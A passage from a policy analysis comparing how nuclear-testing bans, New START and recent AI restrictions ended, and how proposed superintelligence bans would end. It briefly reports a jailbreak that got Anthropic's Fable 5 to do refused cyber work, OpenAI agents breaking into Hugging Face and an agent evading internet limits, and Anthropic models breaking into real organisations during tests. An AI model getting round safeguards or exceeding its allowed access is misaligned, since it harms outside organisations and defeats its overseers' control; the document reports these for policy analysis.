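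The House's narrower exception applied only to tests by the former Soviet Union, so India's test would not have triggered it. Under the enacted wording, a test by any country, however small its arsenal, could permanently end the American ban. India and Pakistan soon declared moratoria of their own, but the text had no *snap-back clause* to restore the ban automatically after a stated event, such as two years without a foreign test. It also does not restore the limits on the number and purpose of tests that applied before October 1996. The sentence is still in the U.S. Code (*Testing of nuclear weapons*, 2018) and is easy to mistake for a ban.

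According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the 1963 treaty still binds the US, as does a 1974 treaty that limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, would forbid all nuclear explosions. Clinton signed it, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. As of August 2025, nine of them, including the US, China and Russia, had not ratified it or had withdrawn their ratification.

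American presidents nevertheless kept to the moratorium as a policy. This is good evidence that voluntary restraint can outlast a legal ban by decades, but restraint was unusually easy for the US. It had carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, more than any other country, and could check its weapons with simulations and with "subcritical" experiments, which produce no self-sustaining nuclear reaction. One analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service argues that a return to testing would mainly help Russia and China catch up.

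### Testing policy since October 2025

On October 29, 2025, President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear warheads, which are the Department of Energy's responsibility. They could not tell whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flight tests, and later remarks from his vice president and defense secretary did not settle the question.

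DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He claimed that China had carried out one on June 22, 2020, and hidden it by "decoupling", which usually means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. His statement gave no supporting data. *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff) reports that US officials said an international monitoring station had picked up the signal. The US has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn to recognise decoupled tests, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

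The dispute is partly about definitions, as it could have been in 1960. The United States says the comprehensive treaty bans any self-sustaining "supercritical" reaction, however small, and since 2019 it has accused Russia of experiments that broke this rule. Very small explosions are hard to detect from abroad, and the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. A government can therefore accuse another of breaking a moratorium, and use the accusation to justify leaving it, even if no neutral body has established the facts.

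In late September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry was still complaining of American *preparations* to test nuclear weapons, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The ministry said Russia would keep its own moratorium but respond if the US or another signatory tested. Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023 to match the US, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

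Trump does not legally need Congress to repeal anything before ordering an underground test. He may still have to wait, because the Congressional Research Service put the required notice at 24 to 36 months. By that estimate, if he made the decision in October 2025, the test could take place in late 2027 at the earliest. A 2012 National Academies study attributed more of that delay to environmental and safety rules than to equipment. The president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, so the delay protects other governments less than it seems to.

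### The expiry of New START

New START, which the US and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. It expired on February 5, 2026.

Most of the treaty's oversight stopped before the treaty ended. Inspectors last visited in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted their work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of inspections to that suspension, probably because the suspension removed any prospect of resuming them. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges that year. For the treaty's last three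 years, each side had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was obeying limits that were still legally in force.

Neither government has accepted new binding limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the old ones for another year if the US did the same. Trump called it a "good idea", but the US had not formally answered by the time the treaty expired, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits only as long as the US did, and that he expected the US to do so for now. DiNanno made no such promise, describing the expiry as the end of American "unilateral restraint" and saying the US could expand its forces if the president ordered it.

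This is close to the position after December 1959, when one government considered itself free to resume nuclear testing and the other promised only not to resume first. It is also fragile because both countries could load stored warheads onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators that Russia could do this faster than the United States.

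Published estimates can't easily show whether either side is still within the limits. Fox News cites experts who put each side's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700, but the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could carry, so an estimate above the 1,550 limit isn't evidence of a breach. Without data exchanges, outsiders have little information to correct such estimates.

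China was never a party, and DiNanno argued that it had used American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal, which he predicted would exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. The complaint resembles the Soviet one about France but has more substance, because China is building a large force rather than a first bomb. But China has only a little over 600 warheads, while the US and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and Beijing says those two should cut first. Demanding that all three join at once lets China block limits on the other two, though Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia alone.

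Talks have not produced a replacement. American and Russian officials agreed in Abu Dhabi in February that they should start negotiating soon, but at the end of September Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In October the US was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

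Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China then held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no agreement on limits, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. By early December 2026, the US and Russia had gone ten months without a binding limit on their nuclear arsenals.

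## AI restrictions that have already been lifted

Restrictions on AI have so far come from individual governments rather than treaties. Several have already ended, in addition to those on police facial recognition in California and Virginia. Italy restricted ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok for a few weeks in early 2026. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, and withdrew the restriction 18 days later. AI companies have also paused and later resumed some of their own work.

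Each government acted against one company's product and left competing products on the market. When the product returned, it was subject to the law that already covered the industry, plus anything the company had agreed to. Italy had a lot of relevant law, but the US federal government had very little.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to do some cybersecurity work it should have refused.

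Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any "foreign person" (Bloomberg, via NewsTimes, 2026). He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

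The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic could apply for a licence, so the order was not strictly a ban. But it worked as one even for American customers, because Anthropic could not keep serving them while it waited. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to verify which users were American and keep the models running for them.

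The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and said that several less capable models, some from other companies, could do the same tasks when it tested them.

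Other researchers would need the Amazon report to check Anthropic's claim by repeating the tests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that its secretary had treated as a national security risk. That makes the lack of a published reason harder to defend, although the secretary could still have been right, since a strong safeguard can have a dangerous flaw.

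### The return of the two models

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Fable 5 stayed restricted.

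The model with fewer safeguards came back first. The government could check a hundred organisations by name, whereas Fable 5's safeguards had to work against anyone who opened an account.

On June 30 Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

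Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

### What the letter required and what Anthropic promised

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. The two lists overlap, but only the items in the middle column were reported as grounds for lifting the restriction.

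| Subject | What Lutnick's letter recorded | What Anthropic promised publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | Detect and address security risks | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and let them test the fixes |
| Future models | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models | Give officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security |
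| Misuse | Report malicious activity to the government | Share its reports on threats before publishing them |
| Research | Nothing reported | Provide staff and computing power for joint work |
| Other companies | Nothing reported | Help to develop a shared voluntary standard |

Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restriction if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. This is weaker than a snap-back clause, which would reimpose the restriction automatically, because an official has to decide to act. The press accounts mention no smaller sanction, and a late report about misuse would hardly justify shutting down a product that hundreds of millions of people can use. The commitments are also vague, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had broken one.

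Anthropic's additional promises are more specific but harder to enforce. If the company stopped giving officials early access, the Federal Trade Commission might argue that it had deceived the public, but that would require a long investigation and rely on an uncertain legal theory. The reported terms also don't prevent the company from loosening the new classifier, which it says it will keep refining to reduce false alarms.

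After a restriction on an AI model is lifted, the remaining laws apply more easily to people who misuse the model than to the company that sells it. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime whether or not the intruder used AI, but no federal statute sets a minimum standard for the safeguards on a model like Fable 5.

By early October 2026, Congress had not filled that gap, which by the strict count had been open at federal level for more than three months, although some state and European laws on AI did apply. The lifting did not create the gap, because Anthropic had lawfully released both models on June 9 without a federal licence, and the lifting on June 30 restored the legal position of three weeks earlier.

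### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions of export law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department sends these notices privately, in what lawyers call "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to cut off every foreigner from a product.

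The main legal objection is that using a model may not count as exporting it. A customer types a request and gets an answer, while the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The department itself said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

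The government could reply that access might eventually transfer the technology, because a foreign competitor could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called *distillation*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. The export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But that would better justify controlling those answers than controlling every use of the model.

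The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users. The government's case is stronger for foreign employees with access to the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But a control aimed at these employees might also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the fix.

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued over the order on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court decided whether the order was lawful, so the Commerce Department can claim the same power again, and another company can challenge it with the same arguments.

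### Criteria for lifting the order

Sacks came closest to publicly stating a condition for lifting the export control. According to InfoQ (2026), he wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue, after which "the export control is lifted" and Fable would return. He did not say how good the fix had to be or who would test it.

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would lead him to withdraw the requirement, who would decide, and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked for answers by June 26, the day of the partial release.

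At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He said the government had based the decision on its evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of both parties were uneasy about the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

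Speed is the best argument for a private letter. If a jailbreak let criminals attack hospitals or power companies, a public rulemaking that took a year would come too late. But an agency can act first and publish its reasons within days, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic would of course prefer a process it could predict, but a competitor or a customer would benefit from that too.

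### The executive order on voluntary review

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order on reviewing advanced models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Sacks, who had lobbied against it, called the shorter period "a game changer" (CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*).

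The order also says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the administration for choosing a voluntary system and then turning to export law. Using export law doesn't formally conflict with the order, which only declines to create a new licensing power and leaves the Commerce Department's existing powers unchanged. But that distinction makes little difference to a company deciding whether to take part. Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

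OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had already faced this pressure. In late June, at the government's request, it initially released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

The 60 days ended on August 1. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration says it finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So the agencies probably met the deadline, but outsiders can't check whether the framework is adequate.

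It is harder to tell whether agencies met the order's 30-day deadlines. One was for setting up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share information about software flaws. On June 30, two days before the deadline, Anthropic referred to the clearinghouse as already established, which is consistent with the agencies having finished on time.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to how long a review takes or how a company can contest the result. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on September 1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), outsiders had no published procedure to compare the release with.

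### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The Garante acted under a law that already covered every company. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting the data to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

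On April 11 the Garante published what OpenAI had to do before it would suspend the order. Most of the changes were due by April 30:

- OpenAI had to explain its use of personal data in a notice that people could read before signing up.
- People in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, had to be able to object to the use of their data for training.
- People had to be able to correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was impossible.
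- OpenAI had to ask users their age, then submit a plan by May 31 for a proper age check that would start by September 30.

OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service on April 28. The Garante welcomed them but kept its investigation open. It could do that because its authority came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied to OpenAI before, during and after the restriction. Anyone in Italy could also check whether OpenAI had met the condition for lifting the restriction by opening ChatGPT and looking for the notice and the objection form.

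In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI for breaches that included the lack of a proper legal basis and an adequate age check. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered an appeal and, according to press reports, annulled it a year later. The Garante could still take the case to Italy's highest court.

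The annulment weakens the case for treating Italy as a model. A regulator that takes 20 months to impose a fine and then loses in court does little to deter a large company. But OpenAI had made the changes long before the fine, because it wanted its Italian users back. The threat of another order may therefore have influenced it more than the prospect of a fine. The Garante showed that it could still issue such orders when it restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

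The Garante's authority was limited. It could deal with privacy and, to some extent, children's access, but it couldn't have set a standard for a model's hacking abilities. Its role also shrank after OpenAI opened a European headquarters in Dublin, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority for OpenAI under the GDPR. The Garante passed its file to Ireland when it announced the fine.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

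Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users had it produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, including some of children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked it on January 10, and Malaysia's communications regulator followed the next day. Malaysia had first sent the companies notices, and said that in their replies they relied mostly on users to report bad images, which doesn't stop Grok from making them.

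Malaysia restored access to Grok on January 23, after X confirmed that it had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1, after X sent a letter describing steps to prevent misuse. Indonesia's ministry said its decision was conditional and that it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

Like Italy, both governments had a continuing legal basis for action, because their laws against obscene or prohibited online content applied to Grok as well as other platforms. But the governments' terms were much less precise than Italy's. Neither published a test that Grok had to pass, such as a set of requests it must refuse, so they depended on the company's account of its safeguards unless they ran their own tests. Users can also easily evade a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

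Pressure from elsewhere may explain the changes better than the two blocks do. X had already begun restricting Grok's image editing in mid-January, while regulators in Britain and the European Union were also investigating or demanding answers. The episode is weak evidence that a short national block alone can make a global company redesign a product.

### Pauses that companies ended themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused one kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

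Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the break-in on August 26. Neither had the legal power to stop the training from restarting two days later. OpenAI judged for itself whether its new controls were good enough, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also changing the rules it would judge itself by.

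OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, but only OpenAI can say when that condition has been met. Reports up to October 7, 2026, did not say that the pause had ended, so its current status would have to be confirmed with the company.

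Anthropic also paused some work and chose when to resume it. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to stop developing a model if it could not make the model adequately safe. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, until a new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

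Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. In an essay that June, it said the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, but that any slowdown would have to be coordinated, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The worry is reasonable, but a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, as it would in a close race.

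The August pause shows that a company may stop some work without having promised to. But the pause was limited, and Anthropic had its own reasons to keep its models from breaking into other organisations' computers. The pause is therefore poor evidence of what either company would do if stopping meant losing its market position for a year.

### Who could act after each restriction ended

The table applies the four questions to the situation just after each restriction ended. For the companies, it describes what would happen if they resumed work too early.

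| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Company pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has authority? | The Commerce Department, on a disputed reading of export law | The Garante, and later mainly the Irish regulator | Each country's communications authority | The company |
| Whom do the duties cover? | Anthropic, through its commitments | Everyone who handles personal data covered by the GDPR | Online platforms generally | Nobody |
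| What is the penalty? | A new licence requirement | A new order, or a fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher | Another block or legal action | None for resuming early |
| Could the regulator act on the first day? | Yes, by letter, but the review framework was unfinished | Yes, and its investigation was still open | Yes, though checking Grok's safeguards was harder | No regulator had the job |

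Italy could lift its order quickly without much risk to privacy because the GDPR still applied to OpenAI and to any competitor with a similar product. The Commerce Department had no comparable law to rely on when it let Fable 5 return. If another company had released an equally capable model with worse safeguards on July 1, none of Anthropic's commitments would have applied to it, and the department would have had to start again with a new letter.

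## How proposed AI moratoria say they would end

Governments have so far restricted particular AI products for a few weeks at a time. Some legislators and campaigners want to stop a whole class of AI work for years or permanently. Most are worried about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. None of their proposals is law, so the drafters can still improve the terms for ending a ban.

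The proposals differ most in what has to happen before work can resume. Under the main US bill, a regulator has to be ready. A public statement from 2025 instead requires scientists to agree that superintelligence can be built safely, which may take much longer than hiring staff and writing rules, or never happen.

### A permanent ban and a pause in one US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause less capable systems, which it calls advanced AI.

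Under the permanent ban, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' press release, defines it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar's earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that also covered AI that only matched human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The change affects what happens after the pause, because companies could apply for permission to build anything the permanent ban doesn't cover. The ban has no exit condition, so only another act of Congress could end it.

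The pause would apply to AI systems whose *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, is 10^25 or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, above that level, so the pause would stop work that large companies have been doing for years.

The pause would start at once. Stan reports that it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors say the regulator must be "up and running" and have both clear rules and processes for reviewing models. These two conditions could be met on different dates, because an agency can be up and running with a third of its posts empty, and hardly any large agency is ever fully staffed. Unless the bill's text settles the matter, a company that wanted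 to resume and an official who wanted to wait could each cite wording in their favor.

It is also unclear from these accounts who would declare the department ready. If the department made that decision, its secretary would effectively choose when the pause ended. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by appointing someone to hire a few reviewers and publish minimal rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts vacant.

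The Senate could also prolong the pause by refusing to confirm a secretary. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. Senate Republicans refused to confirm any director until Congress changed the bureau's structure, and without a director the bureau could not use its new powers over lenders other than banks. President Obama appointed a director while the Senate was away in January 2012, about 18 months after the law passed. If the new AI department also took a year to open and then took the usual one to four years to write a rule, the pause would last two to five years. It could be shorter if Congress allowed interim rules.

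As in Virginia, a delay would prolong the restriction, so companies would have a reason to ask Congress to fund the department. But they would have just as much reason to lobby for repeal. AI companies are already rich and well organised, so the pause would come too late to prevent the political entrenchment that worries Wansley.

The bill's exit condition concerns the regulator more than the technology. A department could have staff, rules and a review process before anyone knew how to tell whether an advanced model was safe. The FAA was an experienced agency in 1973 and still could not identify an acceptable sonic boom. The sponsors would presumably answer that the department could refuse permission for any model it could not judge, which is reasonable if officials are willing to refuse.

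### Charters after the pause

When the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The charter seems to apply to the company and the approval to a particular system, so a company would need both.

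The department would also monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade a shutdown command. If a system turned out to be superintelligent, the department would oversee its destruction.

Another provision may outlast the pause. Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or having AI develop new AI. It is unclear from the press release whether a chartered company could ever work on them. Companies already use AI to write much of their code, so a strict reading of the halt on AI developing new AI could stop ordinary engineering.

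If the charter duty took effect on the day the pause ended, there would be no regulatory gap. The duty would also offer some protection if a court later struck down the department's rules, because nobody could get a charter without them and the work would be illegal again. If the court struck down the charter duty as well, companies would be free to continue, as most of the liquor trade was under federal law for three months in 1935. A snap-back clause that revived the pause would prevent this, but the sponsors' summaries don't mention one.

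A person who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with the law on building nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The summary links these penalties to the ban and the pause but doesn't mention the charter, so readers would need to check the bill for the penalty for working without one. The department would also need smaller sanctions, because dissolving a company over a violation such as a late safety report would be excessive.

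The pause also wouldn't depend on what other countries did. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the published terms don't end the pause if, say, China continues. The American nuclear testing law of 1992, by contrast, let a test by any foreign state end the ban. Some company leaders would support a pause only on similar terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. Such support could disappear as soon as a competitor resumed.

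### The bill's chances after the elections

The Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, even though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. The November 2026 elections could not have removed the main obstacles. If the bill hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. A reintroduced bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, can veto it until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

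A sympathetic majority in either chamber could still hold hearings or put parts of the bill into other legislation. If lawmakers used only parts of the bill, they would need to keep both the pause and the department. Without the pause, companies could carry on while the department wrote its rules. The pause also depends on the department, because no one could meet the condition for ending it otherwise.

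Sanders's earlier bill, from March 2026, had a different exit condition. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted a law "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Congress can end any moratorium by passing a law, so this condition adds little unless the bill defines what the law must contain. A builder might claim that even a weak AI statute had ended the moratorium, and a court would have to decide whether the statute safeguarded the public enough. The September bill is an improvement because a department, rules and reviews are easier to recognise than adequate safeguards.

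### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer. The details here come from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in places from the version Sobel presented.

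The draft would ban superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It sets no compute threshold for the ban. Developing such a system intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk would be a crime. Neither intending to produce benefits nor following a voluntary code would be a defence.

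The draft also covers what it calls precursors. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four AI skills, including hacking and manipulating people. Automated AI research would be a crime in itself.

An individual who built or ran a superintelligent system could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and a daily fine if it continued. On conviction, the court would have to confiscate the models, code and hardware involved and normally order them destroyed.

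The draft's provisions on the ban, monitoring and penalties contain no expiry date, exit condition or licence. They also give ministers no power to make exceptions, unlike British fertility law, which let ministers permit mitochondrial donation. Ministers could add precursors to the lists but could not remove those the draft requires, such as hacking and automated research. Lifting the ban would therefore take a new act of Parliament.

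The precautions would be easier to relax than the ban on superintelligence. Before imposing them, the secretary of state would have to publish an assessment of the dangers they address and explain why they go no further than necessary. The government would have to review that assessment at least every six months. If research showed that a precaution was useless, a developer could use the next review to argue for dropping it. The reviews would not cover the ban, so no one would have to reconsider it, even given very good evidence of safety.

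The draft bill restricts only the skills and types of research described in regulations, so those restrictions would have no effect until ministers wrote the regulations. Until then, developers could be free to automate AI research even after the bill became law, unless the work was reckless or deliberate enough to fall under the main ban. Ministers would also have to set the fines for ignoring precautions.

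ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic prohibition as a first step towards an international agreement, and lists progress towards that agreement among the act's purposes. The agreement would reinforce the ban rather than end it.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support it but was considering narrower measures on national security. A week after Sobel presented the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* dates its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, to November 13. That was a Friday reserved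 for bills from individual MPs, when a single objection can stop a bill that has not been debated. Parliament's record will show whether it got any further.

### A treaty until development is safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants governments to sign a treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. Four of its researchers published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and bans research that brings superintelligence closer.

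The draft would require members to prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level in the US bill, and to monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. To make this verifiable, members would track AI chips and move all but the smallest clusters into facilities that inspectors could check.

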